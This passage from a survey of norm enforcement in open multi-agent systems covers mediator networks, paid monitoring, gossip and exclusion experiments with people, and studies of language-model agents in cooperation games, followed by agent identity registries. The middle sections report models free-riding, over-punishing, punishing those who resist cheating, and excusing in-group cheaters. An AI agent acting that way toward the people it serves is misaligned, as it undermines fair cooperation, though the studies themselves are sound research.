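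Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues refined the mechanism in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (2009). Partners now encrypt their messages and send them through mediators, which can't read them. A victim reports an offence by sending the mediators the readable text. The mediators encrypt this text with the recipient's public key and check that the result matches the message they passed on, so the victim can't invent an offence. The check works only if the same text always produces the same encrypted message. Many encryption programs add random data, so the victim would have to reveal that data too.

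#### Why some routes stay open

Suppose a violator V has two neighbours, A and B. V reaches C through A and cheats C. C tells A, and both stop dealing with V. B was not on the path and has heard nothing, so V can still use B to reach others. If B enforces the norm, it will close this route after V cheats someone through it and the victim reports the offence. If B doesn't enforce the norm, the route stays open however many agents V cheats.

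Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues distinguish four things an enforcer can do. It can avoid known violators as partners, block them by giving them no lists, protect others by leaving violators off the lists it gives out, and inform mediators when it is cheated. If all agents only avoid violators, each pair can have at most one violation, which allows up to 4,950 among 100 agents. If everyone does all four, a violator can cheat only once through each neighbour, so the maximum is twice the number of links, or 1,000 violations in a network with 500 links. Blocking without informing does not lower the maximum, because a violator can cheat distant agents first, before its neighbours know it is a violator.

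These limits are less reassuring when violators help one another. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues give an example with 10 violators and 90 honest agents, where each agent has ten neighbours, about nine of them honest. They calculate a maximum of roughly 90 violations against honest agents if all the honest agents do all four things, compared with 900 if they only avoid violators. But the figure of 90 counts only each violator's own honest neighbours. If a violator's tenth neighbour is another violator with nine other honest neighbours, the first can also go through the second and cheat up to 18 times instead of nine. The paper's general formula allows for such detours, but the example leaves them out.

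#### What the simulations found

The 2006 simulations had 100 agents and 1,000 rounds, and violators made up between 0 and 50 per cent of the population. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues ran each combination of settings 50 times. Agents suffered more violations on average when there were more violators, and fewer when more of the honest agents were enforcers. Exclusion was often incomplete. With 20 per cent violators in two of the three types of network, the number of violations rose again when every honest agent became an enforcer. The researchers think that the violators, with no easy victims left, found paths to one another. When two violators cheat each other, that counts as two violations, so this increase probably doesn't mean that honest agents were worse off.

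The simulations in the 2009 paper covered many more conditions. They had between 10 and 200 agents and ran for between 10 and 200 rounds. Enforcers and violators each made up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the agents. In half of the settings, violators also avoided agents they had identified as enforcers. There were 20 runs for each of 27,648 combinations, or 552,960 in all. The outcome was the violation rate, the percentage of a violator's opportunities to deal with others that ended in a violation. The table below shows the average effects in percentage points.

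| Change | Effect on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| Enforcers rise from 10% to 30% | −8.8 |
| Enforcers rise from 30% to 50% | −9.0 |
| Enforcers leave violators off their lists | −7.4 |
| Enforcers give violators no lists | −3.1 |
| Enforcers inform mediators | −0.3 |
| Random network instead of a tree | −13.4 |
| Small-world network instead of a tree | −13.0 |
| Scale-free network instead of a tree | −12.7 |

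In a tree, every agent except the one at the top has a single link upwards, and in these simulations up to nine links downwards. A small-world network has tight clusters with a few long-distance links, and in a scale-free network a few agents have very many links. The share of violators also had a statistically significant effect on the rate, but the paper doesn't report the size of the effect.

Each additional enforcer helped about as much as the last, with no sign of a tipping point up to 50 per cent enforcers. Informing mediators barely helped, although the theoretical limit of one violation per neighbour depends on mediators being informed. It reduced the violation rate by 1.15 points in runs with fewer rounds than agents, but raised it by 0.4 points in runs with more rounds than agents. Reports helped enforcers identify violators early on, but violators acting as mediators also received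 the reports, which later helped them identify the enforcers. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that victims choose which mediators to tell.

They had expected trees to do best because trees had done so in 2006 and because a tree of 100 agents has only 99 links, which would limit violations to 198 if everyone enforced the norm fully. They attribute the reversal to the agents near the top of the tree, who mediate most dealings and therefore receive most reports. In 2006 only enforcers used these reports, but in the later simulations violators near the top could use them to avoid enforcers. This explanation seems plausible, but the published averages don't test it because they combine runs with and without evasive violators. Also, in every run at least half of the agents were not enforcers, which left violators plenty of others to cheat.

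#### What blocking costs honest agents

Closing the route to a violator can also cut off honest agents that others reach through it. In a tree of 100 agents, for example, the violator might be directly below the top agent and have nine honest agents below it. If the top agent leaves the violator off its lists, the other 90 agents can no longer find those nine. If the nine also refuse to go through the violator, they are cut off entirely. A violator in this position could threaten to split the network unless the others tolerate it.

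The simulations counted violations but not how often blocking prevented honest dealings. They also left out the burdens of enforcement. Real enforcers would have to keep records of violators and give up some partners, so they might leave this work to others.

Extra links would reconnect the nine honest agents but would also give violators new routes. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest treating each new link as high-risk at first. Agents that come through it could deal with the agent at the other end, but would not get a list of its neighbours until they had proved trustworthy. For networks whose designer controls the layout, the researchers recommend either a tree in which the designer runs every agent that has others below it, or a random network with enough links to stay connected when some agents fail. For 100 agents, a tree needs only 99 links, while a random network needs at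 least 456 to stay connected, and they suggest allowing more, for example 500, to cover failures.

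## Whether members will exclude offenders: people and language models

Excluding an offender helps every honest member, but the burden falls only on those who watch for offences and act on them. Each member would therefore prefer to leave enforcement to someone else. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which members who do their share of the common work can still free-ride on enforcement.

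In the four-agent pool from the first section, excluding the free-rider raises each contributor's payoff from 15 to 20. Suppose any contributor can bring this about by spending 3 units on gathering evidence and persuading the others. A contributor that does so gains 2, while one that leaves it to another gains 5. If nobody acts, nobody gains. If the three contributors cannot coordinate and each acts with the same probability *p*, that probability settles where acting and waiting pay equally well:

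5 × (1 − (1 − p)²) = 2

This gives a *p* of about 0.23, so there is a 46 per cent chance that nobody acts. With ten contributors who would each gain 5, that chance rises to 57 per cent. A community with more potential enforcers can therefore be less likely to enforce its rules.

The problem is smaller when exclusion saves effort. In the Trusted Desktop Grid, a worker that refuses a free-rider's job keeps its machine free, so it needs no further reason to refuse. But checking results and warning others take effort, and no single member has much reason to do either.

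### Paying members to watch

Fines could fund monitoring, but an agent in an open system can leave instead of paying them. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues instead fund monitoring from the fees that agents pay to use the system, in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). They had described the scheme in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), using the example of a website where agents post content and a norm forbids, for instance, defamatory comments. Agents pay to post with tokens that have no other value.

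In the simpler case, agents break the norm only by accident, and a post is bad with probability *b*. Agents volunteer to check posts whenever they hold fewer than *k* tokens. Each post then goes through three steps:

1. The agent that wants to post pays one token to another agent, drawn at random from those with fewer than k + 1/b tokens.
2. It asks for a monitor. Every agent with fewer than *k* tokens volunteers, and a random draw picks one of them.
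3. The monitor checks the post. A good post goes online. If the post is bad, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent with at least 1/b tokens pays the monitor 1/b.

If one post in five is bad, a monitor earns five tokens for each bad post it finds, so it averages one token per check, enough to make one post. Checking burdens an agent less than posting benefits it, so an agent that is short of tokens benefits from volunteering to monitor.

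Agents pay one another, so the number of tokens stays constant. If there were too many tokens, everyone could afford to post and nobody would volunteer, but if there were too few, agents often couldn't pay for a post.

#### When enforcement is perfect

Alechina and colleagues prove that this scheme can catch every accidental violation. If there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, there is a threshold *k* at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by departing from the scheme. Monitors then check every post. The proof assumes that monitors recognise every bad post they look at and can prove the violation to others almost instantly.

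Having no monitors is also stable. If no one else volunteers, all posts go online unchecked, and an agent has no reason to volunteer alone. The designer therefore has to announce the scheme and get enough agents to follow it.

Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents gain from breaking the norm and do so on purpose. If monitors caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Monitors would then never earn anything, so they would claim to have checked without looking, and agents would again gain from submitting bad posts.

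The best the designer can do is keep deliberate violations rare. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to the agent and a bad post that gets through is worth κ, which is more than 1. If the system checks a share 1 − 1/κ of posts, both kinds are worth the same on average. For example, if κ is 2, the system checks half of the posts, and a bad post brings 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. The designer then chooses a tolerable share of bad posts, β*, and pays monitors 1/β* tokens for each one they find. To hold agents to that share, the system compares it with the share of bad posts so far, β, and adjusts its checks:

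share of posts checked = 1 − β* ÷ (β × κ)

With a target of 1 per cent and κ = 2, a rise in bad posts to 2 per cent makes the system check three quarters of all posts, so a bad post is worth only 0.5 on average. If the rate falls to half a per cent, checking stops until bad posts become more common. The community needs some offences to keep its monitors interested. It might be able to plant test violations instead, so that monitors have something to find even when members behave.

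#### What the payment does not cover

The scheme rewards members for monitoring but not for excluding offenders. An offender loses its post and its token but stays in the system. Besides posting bad content, a malicious agent could halt the basic version of the system by lying about a token balance, because all agents keep track of everyone's tokens and the system stops if their records disagree. Alechina and colleagues suggest using agreement protocols that tolerate lying agents as long as they make up less than a third of the total.

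In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to what the theory predicts. With 100 agents, the deviation was about ten times as large, which may still be tolerable. The agents were designed to follow the scheme, so the results show that the currency is stable but not whether agents would choose to take part.

The scheme requires quick proof, so it is poorly suited to the grid, where results can be slow to check and refusals hard to judge. *Incentivising monitoring in open normative systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) addressed communities such as Wikipedia, where members have to judge whether conduct was acceptable.

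### Experiments with people

People often exclude free-riders even when they gain nothing from it directly. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, had 216 people play the pool game from the first section, also in groups of four with 10 points each. Each person played six rounds of each of three versions, with new partners in every round:

- In the basic game, people only chose how much to contribute.
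- In the gossip game, they could also send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners.
- In the game with gossip and exclusion, they read any notes about their new partners and could then vote anonymously to exclude one of them. Two votes were enough. The excluded person earned nothing that round, and the other three played on with the pool multiplied by 1.5 instead of 2.

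The smaller multiplier removes the direct gain from exclusion. Suppose the other three contribute *S* points in total and the suspect would contribute *x*. If the suspect stays, each member receives 2 × (S + x) ÷ 4 from the pool. If the suspect goes, each of the others receives 1.5 × S ÷ 3, which is x ÷ 2 less. Excluding a complete free-rider therefore changes nothing for the others, and excluding anyone else loses them points. Voting could still benefit members indirectly if people contributed more once they no longer feared exploitation.

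People did vote to exclude others, and exclusions kept participants out in 15 per cent of rounds. The table below counts those missed rounds as contributions of zero.

| Game | Average contribution in round 1 (of 10) | Average total over six rounds (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 |

The differences in round 1 must come from the threat alone, since nobody had yet written a note or cast a vote. Contributions fell over the rounds in the basic and gossip games, but rose when people could exclude one another. Exclusion lowered earnings at first because it left fewer people to contribute. Individuals earned the most in the exclusion game only from the fifth round, and groups only in the sixth, so a shorter game would have made exclusion seem unprofitable.

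Excluded people increased their contributions by 2.9 points on average when they returned, compared with 0.3 for the others over the same period. Some of this increase probably had nothing to do with exclusion, because voters picked people who had just contributed unusually little, and such people would tend to give more the next time anyway. They also had more room to increase than those who were already generous.

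These participants mostly avoided the second-order problem, because the computer showed them what everyone had contributed, and they could send notes and vote without losing points. They used 82 to 85 per cent of their chances to gossip, and wrote most about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group. The experiment is good evidence that people will warn others and exclude free-riders when doing so is easy. It doesn't show that they would also give something up to find out who the free-riders are.

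People may also punish those who contribute, as Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported in 2008 for some societies. Feinberg and colleagues found no sign of this, since no one who had contributed the most in their group was excluded. But all their participants played at one American university, so community members from elsewhere may not show the same restraint.

### Language models that can pay to punish

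Language models vary much more in whether they contribute and whether they will enforce contributions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven copies of a model over 15 rounds, giving each copy 20 tokens per round. The agents first chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how much to contribute. The program multiplied each group's pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to take three tokens from another member or to give that member one. The instructions explained the rules but set no goal.

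If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, one that contributes nothing saves 20 tokens but loses its share of what they would have produced, 20 × 1.6 ÷ 7 or about 4.6, so it gains about 15.4. If five of the other six each spend one token punishing it, it loses 15 and still gains about 0.4. To make contributing nothing unprofitable, all six have to punish it or some have to spend more than one token, and each keeps more tokens if the others do the punishing.

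The table compares some of the models with people in a similar experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran in the 2000s. A free-riding decision is a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding decisions | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Not reported | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
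| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the older kind of model. Where cooperation succeeded, agents supported it almost entirely with rewards, while people mainly used punishment. A group that never punishes may do well if all its members cooperate, but this experiment can't show how such a group would treat a determined free-rider, because all seven agents ran on the same model. The agents also had no way to exclude anyone, and they couldn't recognise a repeat offender because the program shuffled their names every round.

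*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that a model probably recognises a "public goods game" from its training data, and that the results of such experiments follow largely from the payoffs the experimenters choose. The first point seems right, and it may explain why o1-mini justified free-riding in textbook terms. But the payoffs alone can't explain the results, since every model faced the same ones. Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the payoffs and replaced the standard description with a story for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, and both models still behaved largely as before.

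The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and the contrast between the two kinds of model may not have lasted. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to make cooperation in each agent's interest, reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason first. Binding contracts and a mediator that decides on the agents' behalf were the most effective remedies for capable models, ahead of reputation and repeated play. This result favours explicit communities, whose members sign a contract on joining.

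#### Punishing too much, and punishing the punishers

Some models instead punish too much. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment in which agents played a giving game over ten generations. When they could spend resources to punish one another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

A classic answer to the second-order problem is a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. A 2024 study by Horiguchi and colleagues, also described in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, found that language-model agents can develop one. But when the researchers instructed agents to be very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished anyone who punished it. Horiguchi and colleagues think the other agents saw such punishment as a disturbance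 of order. The result shows that a metanorm enforces whatever most members already do, including cheating, but it isn't evidence of how agents would behave unprompted, because these agents were following an extreme instruction.

### Reputation and gossip among language models

Withholding help from an offender is easier than giving something up to punish it, and self-interested models readily withhold help if they know who the offender is. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told agents to pursue their own long-term interest in a game of giving. In each round, a donor could give up a small amount to provide a partner with a larger benefit. In the next round, the donor became the recipient, with a different agent as its donor. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay or punish its donor directly. In one version, the recipient could comment publicly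 on what the donor had done, with anything from praise to harsh criticism.

A donor that refuses saves *c* now. If its next partner hears about this and refuses in turn, it loses *b* one round later. It should therefore give if

d × b ≥ c

where *d* is the discount factor from the deterrence inequality in the previous section. Without gossip, the next partner knows nothing, and refusing always pays.

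Most of the eight models behaved accordingly. Without gossip, six never gave, while GPT-4o mini gave 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. These are averages over five runs in which each agent made only four decisions as a donor, and some models' rates varied a lot between runs. The four reasoning models gave between 69 and 100 per cent of the time with gossip. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused, which was in their self-interest, but some of the other models kept giving.

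After a donor refused to help, reasoning models mostly criticised it in their gossip, while other models mostly made neutral comments, which give future partners less reason to refuse that donor. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave, the other agents helped it less and less as they learned of its refusals. They withheld help individually and had no procedure for expelling it.

#### Cutting ties

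Agents come closer to excluding others when they can choose whom to meet. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents rate their partners in words and numbers, pass on gossip, and decide after each encounter whether to keep a link to the partner. In the first of three scenarios, pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if neither defects. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and in the third they invested money with one another. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and ran each condition five times. The table shows the share of cooperative behaviour in the last five rounds.

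| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip made little difference here, although it was essential in Zhu and colleagues' game. This is probably because these agents could meet again and learn from their own dealings, while agents in that game never met the same partner twice. Gossip should therefore matter most in large communities where members are usually strangers.

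Ten of the agents were instructed to put their own gain first, even at others' expense, and the other ten to be altruistic and cooperative. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 93 per cent, so most of the selfish agents must have cooperated too. In the same scenario, two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both reached 95 per cent with the full system, compared with 10 and 25 per cent respectively without it.

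Ren and colleagues report that cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those with bad reputations. This is real exclusion, but the evidence is snapshots from single runs, with no count of how many honest agents lost their links. The program also prompted the agents after each encounter to decide whether to keep the link, so they didn't come up with exclusion on their own, and cutting a link took no effort.

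About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, whereas Feinberg and colleagues' participants wrote mostly about low contributors. Members of a community that shares mainly praise can find good partners, but a newcomer would learn little about whom to avoid.

### How models judge a member that refuses an offender

Members will hesitate to exclude an offender if others think worse of them for refusing to cooperate. This problem came up in the earlier analysis of the grid, when deciding which refusals were justified. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested how 21 models judge such cases. They wrote 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help a person with a good or bad reputation, and asked each model whether the one who helped or refused was good or bad.

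Nearly all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one, but they disagreed about helping or refusing someone with a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues compared the models' judgements with four norms from the theory of reputation. To see what each norm would lead to, they simulated a population of 100 simple agents that copied the highest-scoring strategies. Help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up, and everyone shared the same opinion of each agent.

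| Norm | Refusing a bad partner | Helping a bad partner | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Bad | Good | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Stern judging addresses the second-order problem because members gain reputation by refusing offenders and lose it by serving them. It would also discourage the altruists whose help sustains free-riders in the grid. Under image scoring, every refusal lowers a member's standing, so a member that enforces the rules looks like an offender.

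Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions generally moved towards simple standing, which at least doesn't penalise those who refuse to help offenders. In a further test, Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring, apparently because they treated any refusal as uncooperative. Asking agents to promote cooperation may therefore make them less tolerant of members that exclude free-riders.

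Stern judging works only if members agree about who is bad. When each simulated agent kept its own opinions, Llama's norm led to almost no cooperation, because an agent that refused someone it considered bad looked like an offender to everyone who disagreed. Norms close to image scoring did only moderately well but held up much better. A community without shared reputations would probably do better not to judge why its members refuse.

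Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. The study did not test exclusion, but an agent that relied on such judgements could exclude some honest members because of their names.

### Excluding outsiders instead of offenders

Agents may also treat others badly only because they belong to another group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them share points for ten rounds. In later decisions, the agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Chen ran all the experiments on 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main ones on three Claude models.

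Many models gave far more points to their own group because of its name alone when agents could not keep any points themselves. This effect fell to about 2 points out of 10 when agents could keep points. In that case, what they had seen in earlier rounds had a larger effect, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

Chen attributes this to conformity. When agents read a made-up history in which everyone had shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When the history showed their own group favouring the other one, all 15 models favoured the other group too. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions after real rounds, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which each group had favoured its own members. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 0.8 points.

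The most important test for trust communities measured whether agents favoured group membership or good conduct. Each agent saw a history in which a member of its own group had been stingy towards it and an outsider had been generous. Eleven OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, by up to 8.9 points. The four smallest gave more to the stingy member, by up to 4.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini. Some mid-sized models, including GPT-4o, also favoured their own group when group names appeared next to the candidates. A community whose agents run on small models should therefore probably show them each partner's record but not the partner's group.

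#### Following the group's lead

Agents also followed the group's lead when one of its own members cheated. Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the cheater nothing, and nearly all of them spent a point to disavow it publicly when the program offered this option. However, several of the smaller models and o3 were more lenient towards this cheater than towards an outsider who had done the same.

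When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share of agents that paid to disavow the cheater fell to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, 42 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for o3. When the group condemned the cheater, the share also fell among stronger models, from 100 to 67 per cent. This second drop looks like second-order free-riding, since the agents could leave the condemnation to others. It may also be harmless, because the cheater had already been condemned. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 always paid, Sonnet 5.5 paid 12 per cent of the time, and Opus 5.5 never paid.

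Members who are mistreated can leave a group that fails to act against the offenders. In another test, two members of a group targeted an agent for five rounds while the rest went along. When Chen then let the targeted agents give up 3 of their 10 points to leave, 92 to 100 per cent did so on 14 of the 15 models. Almost none did so when they had not been mistreated.

A public reprimand by the rest of the group restored the victim's attachment to the group more than an apology from the offenders or the return of the points. GPT-5.6 Terra later favoured its own group by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after the points were returned, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 if nobody did anything. This fits Ostrom's view that a small first penalty reassures members who cooperate. Chen measured how agents divided points and did not let them vote anyone out, but the victims came close to excluding the offenders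 on their own. On the stronger models, victims still gave the offenders almost nothing many rounds later, even after an apology or a reprimand.

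## Newcomers, changed identities and second chances

An offender that the others refuse to forgive can still get a fresh start by returning under a new name, a practice called whitewashing. The others then see only an agent without a record. They have to trust newcomers enough to deal with them, so that honest ones can build a record, but not so much that an exploiter can keep cheating under new names.

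When agents can freely take new names, a community can't treat offenders worse than it treats newcomers, because an offender can rejoin under a new name. In the beta system, for example, newcomers start at 0.5, so an agent whose score drops below 0.5 does better to abandon its old name and start again.

In the earlier deterrence example, membership was worth 2 per round, the discount factor was 0.9, and a community that caught every offence had to exclude offenders for at least 8 rounds to deter them. If offenders can return under a new name in the next round, this threat works only if all newcomers have to wait 8 rounds for the benefits of membership. That wait reduces the value of membership to an honest newcomer from 20 to 8.6. If the community catches 60 per cent of offences, the wait is 25 rounds and membership is worth 1.4.

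### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a large population whose members pair off at random each period to play the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. After each period a share α of the players leaves, and the same number of new players joins. Everyone can look up the full history of a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

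If nobody could change names, a mild rule would keep everyone cooperating. Players would cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who kept the rule in the last period, and defect for one period against anyone who broke it. If players can change names freely, a rule-breaker avoids this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with everyone, and established players cooperate with one another. When an established player meets a newcomer, however, it defects with probability *q*. This takes 2 from the newcomer and gives the established player 1 more than it would have had. In a large population without mistakes, the average payoffs per period are

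newcomer = 1 − 2(1 − α)q

established player = 1 + αq

and the gap between them is (2 − α)q. An established player that cheats gains 1 immediately. If it is still in the game in the next period, which has a probability of 1 − α, it returns as a newcomer and loses the gap. Cheating therefore does not pay if

(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

If one player in ten leaves after each period, *q* must be about 0.58. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 in its first period, while an established player earns 1.06. The dues lower the population's average payoff by α ÷ (2 − α), or about 5 per cent.

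#### Why other rules do little better

A community could deter cheating without singling out newcomers for penalties if all players stopped cooperating permanently after any offence. But a single mistake or one malicious player would then end all cooperation. Resuming cooperation after a while also fails in a large population, because someone makes a mistake in almost every period.

The community could also waive the dues after any period without an offence. With 1,000 players who each make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, such a period would occur about once in 23,000.

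Friedman and Resnick prove that if the population is large and mistakes are rare but never disappear, no stable pattern of play does noticeably better than "paying dues", in which established players exploit newcomers. Established players have to earn enough more than newcomers on average that none of them would gain by cheating and returning under a new identity. Exploiting newcomers is the most efficient way to create this gap because established players receive part of what newcomers lose. If newcomers instead start with low stakes and build up slowly, nobody receives what they give up.

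The size of the loss depends on the game. Exploiting a newcomer in the prisoner's dilemma reduces the pair's total payoff from 2 to 1. In the Trusted Desktop Grid, a newcomer's dues could be to compute other agents' work units before anyone computes its own. That work would still be useful, so the main loss would be the delay to the newcomer's jobs. Some dues in human markets are similar. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and that people trading game cards online expected newcomers to send their cards first.

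### Fees, deposits, vouching and verified identity

A community can also make new names expensive or hard to get, so that it doesn't have to mistreat newcomers once they are in.

| Requirement | Effect on an offender that wants to return | Honest newcomers it may keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Pays again for each new name | Those with little money or a short stay ahead |
| Deposit | Loses the deposit if someone establishes the offence | Those that can't tie up money |
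| Vouching | Has to find a sponsor again | Those nobody knows |
| Verified identity | Can't get a new name | Those that need privacy |

An entry fee deters cheating as dues do, but without spoiling any dealings. In the example above, a cheater gains 1 and has a 90 per cent chance of needing a new name, so a fee of about 1.1 is enough. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing the fees among the players, so that the average player would get back what it paid. But a player who stayed only briefly would not recover its fee, and others might stay on just to collect the payments.

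If the fees go elsewhere, differences in wealth become a problem. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do. A fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich players, but a poor player gains only about 10 from its entire stay, so it would never join.

A deposit is easier on honest agents than a fee because they can get it back. But someone has to decide when an agent forfeits it, which is why Friedman and Resnick prefer fees. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse deposits for AI agents that sell services. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. Suppose an agent could steal 40 units of its customers' money but would lose 25 in future income by starting again under a new name. It would gain 15 by cheating, so a deposit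 of more than 15 would deter it if it were certain to forfeit the deposit. The deposit has to grow with the amount of money the agent holds. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest business more expensive, which can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

Vouching gives a newcomer part of someone else's reputation. In *AgentValve* (2026), a payment system for open markets of AI agents, a new seller can get its first trust from a party acting as a "trust root", and a new buyer can make its first payment through one. An owner may register several agents, each with a separate record, so this arrangement stops whitewashing only if the trust roots notice when the same owner keeps coming back. Sponsors would probably be more careful if they lost reputation whenever a newcomer they vouched for misbehaved.

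#### Identity without names

Verifying identities is the most direct way to counter whitewashing. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) describes a network in which servers close to mobile users store data for them. Servers must prove their identity before joining, so they can't shed a low trust score. The system also uses blockchain-based authentication to trace users. A blockchain, which is a public ledger shared by many computers, can't prevent whitewashing on its own because, as Gatta and colleagues point out, people can often create new addresses easily. Someone also has to check who owns each address.

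Such checks can drive away people with good reasons to hide their names. Friedman and Resnick mention support groups for people with AIDS, whose members may not want anyone they know to find out about their illness. They propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which hides who someone is but can't be replaced. An intermediary issues each person with only one for a given community, and members refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't have one. A cryptographic method called a blind signature keeps the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope:

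1. A person writes a new identifier on a letter, puts it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks the name and makes sure that this person has not asked before.
3. It signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
4. The person opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to the community.

The intermediary might still guess who owns a new identifier if it appears soon after a request, so people should wait a random length of time before using theirs. Ford and Strauss also blame disposable identities rather than anonymity. They proposed "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person so that each gets only one online persona.

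When the agents are programs, identifiers would have to be limited to one per owner, because an owner could otherwise replace a program that had a bad record with a copy. An honest owner's programs would then share one reputation, even if one was much less reliable than the rest.

### What agent registries provide

The most prominent attempt to give AI agents lasting identities in an open network is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft in August 2025, and the registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The design has three parts:

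- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores scores from the agent's clients. An agent's owner and operators can't rate it, and a client can withdraw a score but not delete it.
- The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all activity on the three busiest blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It counted about 173,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 ratings, but found no validation registry in operation on any of them.

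Only 3 per cent of the agents registered on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 48 per cent of all agents, up to 182 at a time. Because an owner can stockpile identities long before using them, a community that gives older identities more trust should instead base that trust on an agent's past dealings.

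Anyone can register, and nothing ties an agent to a verified owner. A client that looks up an agent without ratings can't tell whether it is new or a returning offender. The registries make an honest agent's record visible and permanent, which gives the agent something to lose, but users must decide how to treat newcomers. False ratings are another problem, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reputation registry can't serve as a trust signal in its current form.

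Under the Ethereum standard *ERC-8004*, an agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell. Ratings are attached to the agent's ID number, so a buyer can get a good record it did not earn. In the standard's official discussion, one developer objected that a rated agent might not produce the same results after a sale. According to a later version of the standard, registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

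Offenders can also move to another blockchain. An agent may list its identities on other chains in its description file, but nobody verifies the list, and an offender has no reason to complete it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would let an owner link an agent's identities with a signed proof. Penalties would stay with the agent even if it later removed the link to the chain where it offended, but good ratings would count only while the link was in place. Linking alone wouldn't stop an owner from starting again with a new agent.

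### Refusing newcomers in the Trusted Desktop Grid

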